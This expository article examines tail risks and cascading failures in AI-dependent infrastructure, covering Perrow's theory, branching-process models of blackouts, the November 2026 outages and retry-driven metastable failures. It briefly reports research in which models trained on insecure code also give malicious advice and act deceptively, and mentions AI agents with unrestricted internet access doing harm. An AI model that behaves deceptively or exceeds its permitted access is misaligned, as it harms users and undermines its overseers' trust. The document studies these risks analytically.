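# Tail Risks and Cascading Failures in Infrastructure That Relies on AI: How Failures Spread and How Resilient Design Responds

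## What tail risks and cascading failures are

A tail risk is a risk of low probability and very large loss. The name comes from statistics, where such events lie in the tail, or thin far end, of a curve of possible outcomes. A cascading failure, or cascade, is a sequence in which one part fails and causes others to fail. Engineers study the two together because when a small fault in a power grid, bank or computer network leads to a very large loss, it often does so through a cascade. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant both because operators use it to monitor and adjust infrastructure and because it runs in data centres that need power, cooling and network connections.

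### A stuck sensor and a hospital

In an invented case, a town's water utility uses an AI controller to set its pump speeds. One night the level sensor in the main storage tank sticks and shows the tank as full. The controller slows the pumps, which would be correct for a full tank, while the town goes on drawing water. By four in the morning the tank is almost empty and the hospital, which stands on a hill, has lost water pressure. The hospital's cooling plant needs mains water, so it shuts down. The server room overheats, doctors lose access to patient records, and the hospital diverts ambulances to the next town, where the emergency department is already full.

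The stuck sensor triggered the failure, but the failure spread for other reasons: the controller relied on one sensor, nobody on the night shift checked the tank, the hospital stored no water and the next town had no spare beds. If almost any of these had been different, the stuck sensor would have led only to a repair visit by the utility.

Coupling is how quickly and strongly a change in one part forces a change in another. Here it is tight, so there is little time or slack between the empty tank and the hot server room. A day's supply of water on the hospital roof would loosen it and give somebody a day to find the sensor. People who model cascades also estimate a propagation rate, λ (lambda), which is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. They use it to work out how large a cascade is likely to grow. In a metastable failure, a system stays overloaded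 even after the trigger is gone because its own responses sustain the overload. A telephone line can stay jammed this way because callers who fail to get through dial again.

Now suppose that the company that makes the pump controller sends a faulty update to thirty utilities, and thirty towns lose pressure on the same night. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once from one shared cause. Closing the pipes between the towns would not have stopped it, because the failure did not spread from one town to another. Common-cause failures are more likely under monoculture, where many users rely on the same model, software or supplier.

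A second water-level sensor would make the utility more robust, meaning better able to keep working under disturbances that somebody foresaw, such as a stuck sensor. Resilience is the broader ability to limit, absorb, recover from and adapt to disturbances, including those that nobody foresaw. Staff who can still run the pumps by hand make the utility more resilient, whatever has gone wrong with the controller. Designers can also add resilience through containment, which keeps a failure inside a bounded part of the system (for example, by giving the hospital a separate supply zone), and graceful degradation, which is a planned move to a reduced but useful level of service. For example, a controller that reverted to a fixed pumping timetable whenever its readings conflicted would waste some electricity but keep the taps running.

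Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, break a risk into parts with a notional equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

The signs show that the factors interact, and don't represent arithmetic on measured quantities. In the invented town, the hazard is the loss of pressure. The hospital's position on the hill is its exposure, its lack of stored water is its vulnerability, and paper records would have been part of its ability to cope. A better sensor reduces only the hazard. Engineers often state a component's reliability in "nines". A component that works with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99.99% is four nines. The number of nines measures how often the component fails, but the damage from a failure depends on what surrounds the component. If the sizes of failures follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large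 events are much more likely than under a bell curve, a long record of small incidents is little evidence that the next one will be small.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In 1979 the sociologist Charles Perrow agreed to write a paper about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The work led to his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which he argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in some systems, however hard people try to prevent them.

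An Ohio University course's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* describes what happened at the plant. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from some seals and caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but a maintenance crew had closed their valves two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. With no heat leaving the reactor, pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then it stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. It stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of the core's capacity. The pump stoppage, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light all took effect within thirteen seconds.

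Perrow attributed accidents of this kind to two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, the tendency of separate failures to interact in ways that no designer planned and no operator can understand at the time. Sometimes parts that were never designed to be connected affect each other simply because they are close together. In one of his cases, the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. Oil leaked from the gashed tank into the adjacent pump room and then into the hot engine room, where it turned to gas and exploded.

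The other property is tight coupling. By Perrow's definition, a tightly coupled process cannot be delayed, its steps must follow one fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only buffers are those that designers built in beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them.

Perrow thought that systems with both surprising interactions and tight coupling cannot be managed effectively. Operators need to be free to act at once on their own judgement when interactions surprise them, but tight coupling requires central control, because what one operator does immediately changes the others' tasks. An organisation can hardly provide both. The standard engineering remedy is redundancy (spare components that take over when the main one fails), but every spare adds parts and so adds possible interactions.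 Perrow drew here on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had concluded that added complexity was itself a source of failures that strike several components together.

The word "normal" in Perrow's title describes a property of the system, not how often accidents happen, though many readers have misunderstood it: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He also kept the category narrow. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) excludes both Chernobyl and Fukushima, because a normal accident requires an organisation that tries hard to be safe, and Fukushima's operator had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical of the idea. It argues that the hazards behind the famous disasters, including Three Mile Island, were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act for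 social, political and economic reasons. The two views can be reconciled, because an operator may be unable to make sense of the control panel during an accident even if someone elsewhere in the company had already documented the hazard.

### The reply from high-reliability research

Some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. This observation prompted a rival line of research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts traces it to herself, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. They and their colleagues studied organisations including air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and looked for what these "high-reliability organisations" had in common. Leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly and studied near misses, and the people closest to a problem had authority to act on it. *High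 reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who took the theory's core to be that well-designed organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties". The theory also offers an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control, because staff can make decisions locally if training and a common culture have already centralised the goals.

Sagan then used the history of American nuclear weapons to test the two theories against each other. Fabian Purcell's review of Sagan's 1993 book, *The Limits of Safety*, lists the test cases: the Cuban missile crisis, the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland, and later events such as the 1973 alert, which showed whether the military had learned from its earlier errors. Sagan found near-accidents that outsiders had not known about. In a conference summary, also titled *Limits of safety*, he named three limits on the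 safety of such organisations: redundant safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, tight coupling lets one failure quickly cause others, and members' parochial interests hinder learning.

His findings favour Perrow, but they do not settle the matter, because the same record contains no accidental nuclear detonation. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, thought the dispute could not be settled as it stood, because both camps had misjudged how tightly coupled their examples were. Perrow had rated whole industries. He put aircraft in his most dangerous category, although their accident rates are very low, and manufacturing in the safest, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. He conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred the degree of coupling from the number of accidents,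 which would make the theory circular. The Berkeley group had treated air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that good organisation kept safe, but the system's designers had deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the airspace into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes.

On this account, engineers largely choose how tightly coupled a system is, and they often choose tighter coupling because loose designs tend to be less efficient. Perrow's two properties remain a good guide to where a failure will be hard to understand and hard to stop, but his conclusions about entire industries are much weaker.

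Coupling can also change without anyone choosing it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile high-reliability research with Perrow's theory by applying them to different periods. In their account, high-reliability research describes the years of safe operation, when a good safety record breeds complacency and daily practice slowly departs from written procedure. Perrow's theory describes the emergency that follows, when staff can no longer coordinate as closely as they need to.

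### AI as a complex system

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. In complex systems, such as insect colonies and financial markets, many parts interact, and the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from the properties of the parts. They argue that AI systems and their surroundings have the feedback loops, dense interconnection and abilities that appear unpredictably with scale that are typical of complex systems. Systems with these features are prone to rare and very large cascades, so AI should be prone to them too. They therefore argue for early and adaptable regulation.

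Some steps of the argument have much stronger support than others. There is direct evidence of feedback. Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which training on the output of other models degraded new models in some circumstances, and they point to house-price algorithms whose estimates influence the prices used for later estimates. There is also evidence that one flaw can appear in many places. Models that produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated settings, and an attack that works on one model can work on others with similar architecture. These latter findings are evidence of shared weaknesses, which can lead to common-cause failures, but not of one AI system's failure causing another's.

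The argument about cascades between connected systems is an analogy to a power cut that takes down internet connections, where the lost connections then cause further power cuts. That example doesn't involve AI, but Kolt and colleagues write that similar dynamics "could—and perhaps already do" arise in AI. They also compare models gaining new abilities to water freezing, and present this as an analogy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment to describe the interactions that actually occur there.

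Kolt and colleagues argue that a tail risk may need no defect in any one AI system. Commercial incentives can lead companies to put AI into high-stakes settings without sufficient safeguards, and the danger comes from that combination. Safety engineers accept the general principle that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, as Kroll and colleagues stress. Their AI example is a model that American healthcare providers used to allocate care to high-risk patients. Its developers used healthcare costs as a measure of how ill a patient was. Because Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model systematically underestimated their needs. The model had not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, so the case supports the claim that harm can occur without a broken part. But no failure cascaded, so the claim about tail risk remains an inference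 from older industries.

### Where AI advises, controls and depends

How far this applies to infrastructure depends on what AI does there. Nine agencies from seven countries described those uses in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

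At the lowest levels of the map, AI has direct control. Some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. In the supervisory systems above them, AI is mostly advisory. Predictive models flag early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, are typically used in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. AI agents, which take actions towards a goal, often with tools and over many steps, are typically used there too. The agencies mixed established uses with potential ones, so the map doesn't show how common each use is. The pump controller in the invented town has more authority than most of the uses on the map.

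In practice, AI advice can come close to control. *The Missing Variable* (2025) describes a control room where an AI alert directly triggers the operator's action. If the operator acts on every alert, the human step adds little slack. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses and may lose the skill of running equipment without it. They also warn that adding AI usually makes the overall system more complex. By Perrow's reasoning, such an installation is more prone to accidents because it is both more complex and more tightly coupled, although the agencies list these risks without measuring them.

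AI also depends on infrastructure, because it needs electricity, cooling and communications wherever it runs. A loop forms when AI helps run those same services. Kolt and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres it runs on, so a single failure could have far wider consequences. The invented town would have such a loop if its pump controller ran in a data centre that drew its cooling water from the same tank.

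## How often small failures become large ones

Most faults like the stuck sensor in the invented town end in a repair visit. The chance that one grows into a much larger failure depends heavily on the propagation rate, λ, and basic probability theory gives a first estimate.

### A model of cascade size

In *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004) modeled power grid failures with a branching process, a type of model long used for family trees and epidemics. One component fails and causes a random number of further failures. Each of those can cause more in the same way, and the cascade ends when a round of failures causes no others. The number of failures each one directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, which is a good approximation when each failure has a small, independent chance of bringing down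 each of many other components. When λ = 0.5, a failure causes no others 61% of the time, one other 30% of the time, and two or more 9% of the time.

The first failure in a cascade causes λ others on average, those cause λ², and so on. If λ is below 1, the mean total is therefore 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ) failures. If a storm starts the cascade with an average of θ failures instead of one, the mean total is θ/(1 − λ).

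To find the chance of a very large cascade we need the whole distribution. In a cascade of exactly n failures, those n failures together cause n − 1 others, namely all except the first. The number that n failures cause together is Poisson with mean λn, so it equals n − 1 with probability e^(−λn)(λn)^(n−1)/(n−1)!. This overcounts, because in some of those cases the cascade would have died out before it reached n. Write the number of failures that each component causes around a circle, and exactly one of the n starting points gives a cascade that survives to the end. Dividing by n therefore gives the correct probability, which is the Borel distribution:

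P(n) = e^(−λn) (λn)^(n−1) / n!

For large n, a standard approximation to the factorial turns this into

P(n) ≈ n^(−3/2) × (λe^(1−λ))^n ÷ (λ√(2π))

The middle factor is 0.82^n at λ = 0.5, which shrinks very fast as n grows. At λ = 0.9 it is 0.995^n, which shrinks much more slowly. At λ = 1 it equals 1 for every n, so the probability falls only as n^(−3/2). Under this power law, a cascade ten times as large is about 32 times less likely. Dobson and colleagues note that branching processes in general share this exponent at λ = 1, so it does not depend on the Poisson assumption.

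| λ | Mean total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1.7 in 100 billion |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | infinite | 37% | 8.0% |

When λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the mean cascade size grows fivefold, while the chance of 100 or more failures grows about a billionfold. Everyday incidents change much less, and even at λ = 0.9 more than half of all cascades stop after one or two failures. Staff who see mostly small incidents could therefore easily miss the increase in risk.

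Dobson and colleagues expect λ to rise with load. A grid that carries almost nothing has spare capacity everywhere, so λ is below 1. If every line is at its limit, one failure overloads many other lines, and λ is above 1. The critical load, where λ equals 1, is somewhere in between. They therefore propose, as a design rule, keeping λ under a ceiling set safely below 1. This costs money because the operator generally has to send less power through the same lines.

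### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the layout of the network, the physics and the operators. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) treats this simplicity as an advantage, because the model can predict the total number of outages without the details of how each one happened. But it doesn't predict which lines will fail or show what an operator could do about the failures.

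The model also assumes that failures spreading along different branches never interact, and that the system has infinitely many parts. Dobson and colleagues addressed the second assumption by treating any cascade beyond a certain size as a failure of the whole system. The first is harder to fix. Two failures that are harmless on their own may together overload a third component, the kind of surprising interaction that worried Perrow. Common-cause failures also need separate treatment. When a faulty update stops the pumps in thirty towns at once, those are thirty initial failures (a large θ), and a low λ does nothing to reduce them.

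A version of the model with several types of component can represent dependence between systems. Suppose each power failure causes on average 0.4 further power failures and 0.5 communications failures, and each communications failure causes on average 0.4 further communications failures and 0.5 power failures. An engineer who studied either network alone would measure λ = 0.4 and expect short cascades. But across both networks each failure causes 0.9 others on average, so cascades tend to be longer than the engineer expects. In general, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these rates.

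### What blackout records contain

In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) estimated λ using only the timing of 8,864 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They counted a new cascade when more than an hour passed between outages, since operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute marked a new generation. This gave 5,227 cascades, the longest with 110 generations.

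The 6,254 outages in the initial generation led to 1,143 in the next, so λ began at 1,143/6,254 = 0.18. It then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 before levelling off at roughly 0.75, as expected if each outage weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. The average over all generations was 0.29, but using that figure for every generation would badly underestimate long cascades. It implies about 0.03 outages in the tenth generation after the initial one, but the utility recorded 31.

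With the rising values of λ, the model closely reproduced the distribution of total outages. This is more a check on consistency than a forecast, because the rates came from the same ten years of data. The calculation can still guide prevention, since Dobson and Carreras found that reducing λ in the early generations does the most to prevent long cascades.

These measurements put λ below 1, but some researchers suspect that grids tend towards the critical point on their own, which would explain why blackout sizes seem to follow a power law. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes this as a conjecture and notes that the mechanism is unclear.

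The evidence that large blackouts are unexpectedly common is much firmer. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) uses 22 years of reports to the industry's reliability body and measures each blackout by the megawatts (MW) of demand that lost supply. Scaled up to 200 years, the record for the western grid gives 441 blackouts above 500 MW, 243 above 1,000 MW and 18 above 10,000 MW. That is one blackout above 10,000 MW about every 11 years. The count falls by 45% between 500 and 1,000 MW. If it kept falling by 45% for every further 500 MW, as it would under an exponential distribution, a blackout above 10,000 MW would happen once in nearly 40,000 years.

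Carreras and colleagues also estimated risk by multiplying the probability of a blackout by its cost. They took cost to grow as the 1.5th power of size, on the rough assumption that larger blackouts last longer, and found that blackouts above 1,000 MW carried more than ten times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. However, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, found no significant correlation between size and duration, although the records of duration are poor. If cost is instead proportional to size, the ratio in the 2016 calculation falls to a little under three.

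Hines and colleagues also found that large blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, even after adjusting for growing demand, although utilities added a great deal of information technology to grid control in that period. The records don't show how many large blackouts there would have been without the technology. They also combine blackouts from cascades with those from hurricanes and ice storms, and many reports are too brief to tell the two apart, so a heavy tail in blackout sizes is not by itself evidence for the branching model.

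### How sure anyone can be about the tail

Researchers often identify a power law by plotting frequency against size on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warned that a straight line is weak evidence, because other distributions can also look straight over a wide range. The log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, is especially hard to distinguish from a power law. Clauset and his colleagues tested 24 datasets conjectured to follow power laws. They firmly rejected the power law for seven and found convincing support for it in only one, the frequency of words in English text.

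Their blackout data covered 211 events, of which 59 were large enough to count as the tail. A power law fitted well, but so did a log-normal, and with so few events they could not confidently exclude even an exponential. They rated the support for a power law "moderate". Hines and colleagues later used a larger and more carefully filtered dataset and called the support strong. They compared the power law with a Weibull distribution, a common choice in reliability engineering, which failed to predict the largest blackouts. That makes a thin tail very unlikely but does not rule out a log-normal.

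For many purposes the difference is unimportant, since the log-normal also has a heavy tail and a planner should expect occasional very large events either way. It matters when someone extrapolates. Hines and colleagues extended their power law to estimate the size of a once-in-100-years blackout in North America, and got 186,000 MW. Carreras and colleagues estimated that a blackout of the entire western grid would be about 150,000 MW, and the largest in their western record was 30,390 MW. A different curve that fitted the same data equally well could give a very different 100-year figure, so I would treat this one as an illustration of the method.

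### Why well-tuned systems stay fragile

Heavy tails can also come from good engineering. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, showed this with a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Sparks land more often in some places than in others, and each one burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive and can leave squares empty as firebreaks. The best plan concentrates firebreaks where sparks are common, which keeps the likely fires small but lets a rare spark elsewhere burn a large patch. Fire sizes follow a power law even when the spark locations follow a bell curve, and the forest doesn't need to be near a critical point.

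The resulting forest yields far more timber than a random one and copes very well with the sparks the forester planned for, but badly with anything else. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in computer networks, which tolerate the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to bugs in network software.

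They stress that the model is not a realistic picture of any particular system, including forests. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, pointed out that its power law is much steeper than that of real forest fires. Newman and colleagues also showed that the heavy tail depends on the forester's goal. Maximising the average harvest treats the loss of the whole forest as no worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount. A forester who gives extra weight to very large losses will build patches of more even size. In one simulation, strong risk aversion eliminated losses of the whole forest and reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888 of the forest. The reduction could be larger in other systems.

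This account of fragility is more hopeful than Perrow's because it treats the worst case as partly a matter of choice. By analogy, an AI controller that learns to cut reserves on ordinary days could leave a power or water system more vulnerable on unusual ones. The forest model makes this plausible, but it does not include AI, and the size of the effect would depend on what the operator set the controller to optimise.

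### What testing can rule out

An operator who tests the controller and sees no failures can only put an upper bound on its probability of failure. If the true probability is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

Running 1,000 tests without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A pump controller that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, and at a 0.3% failure rate about four of those would be wrong. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, the operator needs three million tests without a failure.

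These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand tests that are small variations on ten situations may provide little more information than ten tests, for which the bound is 26%. The operator also can't test situations nobody has thought of, which is where Carlson and Doyle would expect a well-tuned system to be weakest.

Failures also stop being independent once a cascade has begun. If a main pump and its backup each fail independently on one day in 1,000, both fail on one day in a million. But if the backup has a one in ten chance of failing when the main pump does, perhaps because it suddenly has to carry the full load, both fail on one day in 10,000. Testing each pump separately would not reveal this hundredfold difference. The utility's line outages followed the same pattern, with λ quadrupling as cascades went on.

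A record of past incidents has a similar weakness. At λ = 0.9, there is a 42% chance that none of 50 cascades reaches 100 failures. Measuring λ itself is easier, since every small incident provides some information about it. Carreras and colleagues recommend this approach for power lines and report that a year of data from a large utility is enough to estimate λ. The estimate has to be accurate, however, because the chance of 100 or more failures is twelve times as high at λ = 0.9 as at 0.8.

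### Putting a number on the tail

The average loss across all cases is a poor guide to a heavy-tailed risk, so risk managers often use expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk. At the 95% level, this is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

In a hypothetical comparison of two water system designs over 100 equally likely years, Design A loses $1 million in 95 of the years and $3 million in the other five. Design B loses nothing in 95 years, $2.5 million in four, and $100 million in one. Both lose $1.1 million a year on average, and B loses less than A in 99 of the 100 years. But the expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst five years, is $3 million for A and $22 million for B.

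This comparison depends on someone knowing about the $100 million year. If we remove it from B's history, the estimated shortfall drops to about $2 million, and B looks safer than A. A real 100-year record of design B would have a 37% chance of containing no such year. For this reason, Carreras and colleagues advise against using either averages or conditional value at risk for blackouts, and prefer to publish the whole distribution. On the western grid, a single year's average blackout size was within 500 MW of the true mean only 15% of the time. Expected shortfall is still useful for comparing designs under stated assumptions, as long as nobody treats it as a measurement of the tail.

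### The outages of November 2026

The same difficulty arises in working out whether AI is making large failures more common. A run of outages in the United States in mid-November 2026, listed in *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026), led many people to suspect that it was.

| Date | Organisation | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other services down for nearly 24 hours | Software bug introduced in July |
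| 13 November | Workday | Outage for more than 10,000 client companies | Unintended link between recovery systems and live databases |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nationwide ground stop, with 12,462 flights cancelled | Overloaded routers |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Delayed departures | Unspecified technology problem |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers unable to log in or move money for much of the day | Software bug in the bank's own systems |
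| 17 November | Apple | Trouble with iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | Internal update |

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing to the recent outages. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said officials had looked closely at the outages and ruled out cyberattacks (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*).

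*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a service that collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. Yet Downdetector counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. The two figures are compatible because a few very large failures can produce many reports. If the sizes of failures are heavy-tailed, some weeks will look like this even without a common cause.

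Outages also cluster by chance. Suppose major outages occur independently at an average rate of five every 30 days, or about 1.17 a week. Under a Poisson distribution, any week has a 3.1% chance of four or more. The chance of at least one such week in a year is 1 − 0.969^52, or about 80%. On average, about six weeks a year have three or more.

Downdetector can't have counted all six entries in the table as major, since it found just three major outages in a month. A definition broad enough to include all six would also include more outages in ordinary months, so the right baseline would be higher than five. A week with six or more would therefore occur in more than the roughly 7% of years implied by a baseline of five.

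Chance is therefore enough to explain the cluster, but the calculation doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because a real change can go unnoticed in monthly counts this small. If AI had raised the rate from five major outages a month to six, an analyst would need about three and a half years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

Most of the experts Walker interviewed doubted that the outages had a shared origin. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, said the outages had very little in common. She called them cascading failures of a kind that is decades old, with "nothing to do with shipping code with AI." The security technologist Bruce Schneier said people see patterns whether or not they are there. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, was more worried. He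 thought organisations were pushing complex systems to run faster and more cheaply while cutting cross-checks and stress tests. This criticism of management under pressure would apply with or without AI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, by contrast blamed AI for part of the trouble in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (2026). He gave three reasons: inexperienced people are using AI to write code they don't understand, AI agents with unrestricted internet access can do considerable harm, and criminals and states can exploit the models. These hazards are plausible, but he did not trace any of the six outages to them. Clayton's statement also counts against the third as an explanation for these outages.

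AI could have contributed less directly, through hurried patching. AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in a few months, and companies are rushing to fix them before attackers can use them. Clayton attributed the outages to patching "on much larger scale" than before. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI tools were finding bugs at "breakneck" speed and that the company had to deploy fixes at once, without the careful testing it used to do. Barmann (2026) relays those remarks in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* and adds that companies now install fixes in the middle of the week instead of waiting for a quiet weekend night, as they once did.

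This is the most credible link to AI, but it fits some cases better than others. Apple's internal update could have been a hurried patch, although Apple didn't describe it as one. Microsoft's main bug dated from July, so a November rush doesn't explain it well, though Deutscher mentions a second bug that appeared the day before the outage. The FAA had trouble with routers, and United gave no details. Walker writes that most of the outages were attributed to patching, but the causes the organisations gave only partly support this.

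The other indirect route is that AI helps engineers write code faster than colleagues can review it, so more mistakes may get through. Testing this would require comparing the share of software changes that cause incidents on teams that use AI heavily with the share on similar teams that don't. None of the officials or experts in these accounts gave those figures.

The total number of changes matters as well, because a service can become less stable even as each change becomes safer. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 1% of them cause an incident, for a total of ten incidents. If AI doubles the number of changes and lowers the share that cause an incident to 0.75%, the company now has fifteen incidents a month. With security patches, slowing down also carries a risk, because testing each fix gives attackers more time to cause an outage.

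## Overload, retries and recoveries that spread the failure

The propagation rate λ measures how many further failures each failure causes, but not how it causes them. Overload is one common way that failures spread in power grids and computer networks. When a part fails, its work moves to other parts, some of which may not have enough spare capacity.

### Where the load goes

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, built a simple model of this process. Every node in their network (a server or a substation, say) sends one unit of traffic to every other node along the shortest route, and a node's load is the traffic that passes through it. Because capacity costs money, they assume that each node has only a fixed margin above its normal load:

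Capacity = (1 + α) × normal load

The tolerance, α (alpha), is how much more than its usual load a node can carry, as a fraction of that load. At α = 0.5, it can carry 50% more. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes, which changes the loads on the other nodes. Any node now over its capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is over capacity.

Four servers are enough to show how this works. Suppose they normally handle 30, 60, 90 and 120 requests a second, and a load balancer (software that distributes requests among servers) splits a failed server's work equally among the survivors. With α = 0.4, the failure of server B has these effects:

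| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Capacity | 42 | 84 | 126 | 168 |
| Load after B fails | 50 (fails) | – | 110 | 140 |
| Load after A fails | – | – | 135 (fails) | 165 |
| Load after C fails | – | – | – | 300 (fails) |

With α = 0.7, server A could handle 51 requests a second, so it would survive B's failure and no cascade would start. At α = 0.5, A would fail, but C would reach exactly its limit of 135 and the cascade would stop there. A small cut in the margin, from 0.5 to 0.4, therefore causes all four servers to fail instead of two.

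The cascade at α = 0.4 begins even though the three servers left after B fails can handle 336 requests a second in total and only 300 are arriving. All three would survive if the load balancer divided B's work in proportion to each server's spare capacity. Instead, it splits the work equally, which overloads the smallest server. Once that server fails, the other two have too little capacity for the load.

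It also matters which server fails first. Even at α = 0.7, losing D, the busiest, brings down the other three. Motter and Lai found the same weakness in large networks where a few nodes carry far more load than the rest. Disabling a single key node can set off a cascade through much of such a network. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015), which uses a version of the model with limited link capacity, gives an example where one broken link overloads others far away. An engineer who checks only near the fault could miss these overloads.

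In this model, demand stays the same and failed nodes never come back. In a real outage, users retry their requests and engineers restart servers, and both can prolong the failure.

### Why a service can stay down after the trigger has gone

Software can get stuck in a metastable failure much as a telephone line stays jammed when callers keep redialling. Suppose a database can handle 300 queries a second, as in an example from the programming site The Coder Cafe, and an application normally sends it 200. If an answer takes more than a second, the application gives up waiting and resends the query, up to three attempts in all.

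A backup job halves the database's capacity to 150 queries a second for a minute. Queries arrive faster than the database can answer them, so a queue forms. Once the wait exceeds a second, the application starts sending repeats. Nothing cancels the abandoned queries, so the database still spends time answering them. Soon every answer is late, and the application is sending each of the 200 original queries three times, for a total of 600 a second.

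When the backup job ends, capacity returns to 300 queries a second, but demand is now 600. The queue keeps growing, answers stay late and the application keeps repeating its queries. Without changing the software, the operator can break the loop only by cutting new queries below 100 a second, because each one is sent three times. The database recovers by itself at loads below 100, but between 100 and 300 it works well only until something disturbs it. At 200, a third of its capacity is free, so an operator looking at the usual charts would probably think it safe.

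The loop depends on wasted work as well as retries. If the database skipped abandoned queries, it could complete 300 useful ones a second, more than the 200 new ones that arrive, and the queue would clear.

Retries add little load when few requests fail, which makes their danger easy to overlook. If a client makes up to three attempts per request, and each attempt fails independently with probability f, it makes 1 + f + f² attempts on average. That is 1.01 when 1% of attempts fail and 1.11 when 10% do, but it rises to 1.75 at 50% and to 3 when everything fails. Layers of software can multiply the effect. If an app, the service behind it and that service's database software each make up to three attempts, one tap on a screen can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database queries.

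*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) brought failures of this kind, which can look very different from one another, into a single framework. In a passage that the engineer Brooker (2021) quotes, Bronson and colleagues treat the feedback loop, not the trigger, as the root cause, because many triggers can start the same loop and fixing one leaves the others. Caches can create a loop too. A cache stores recent answers so that the database doesn't have to work them out again. If the cache is suddenly empty, every query goes to the database, which may then be too slow to refill it.

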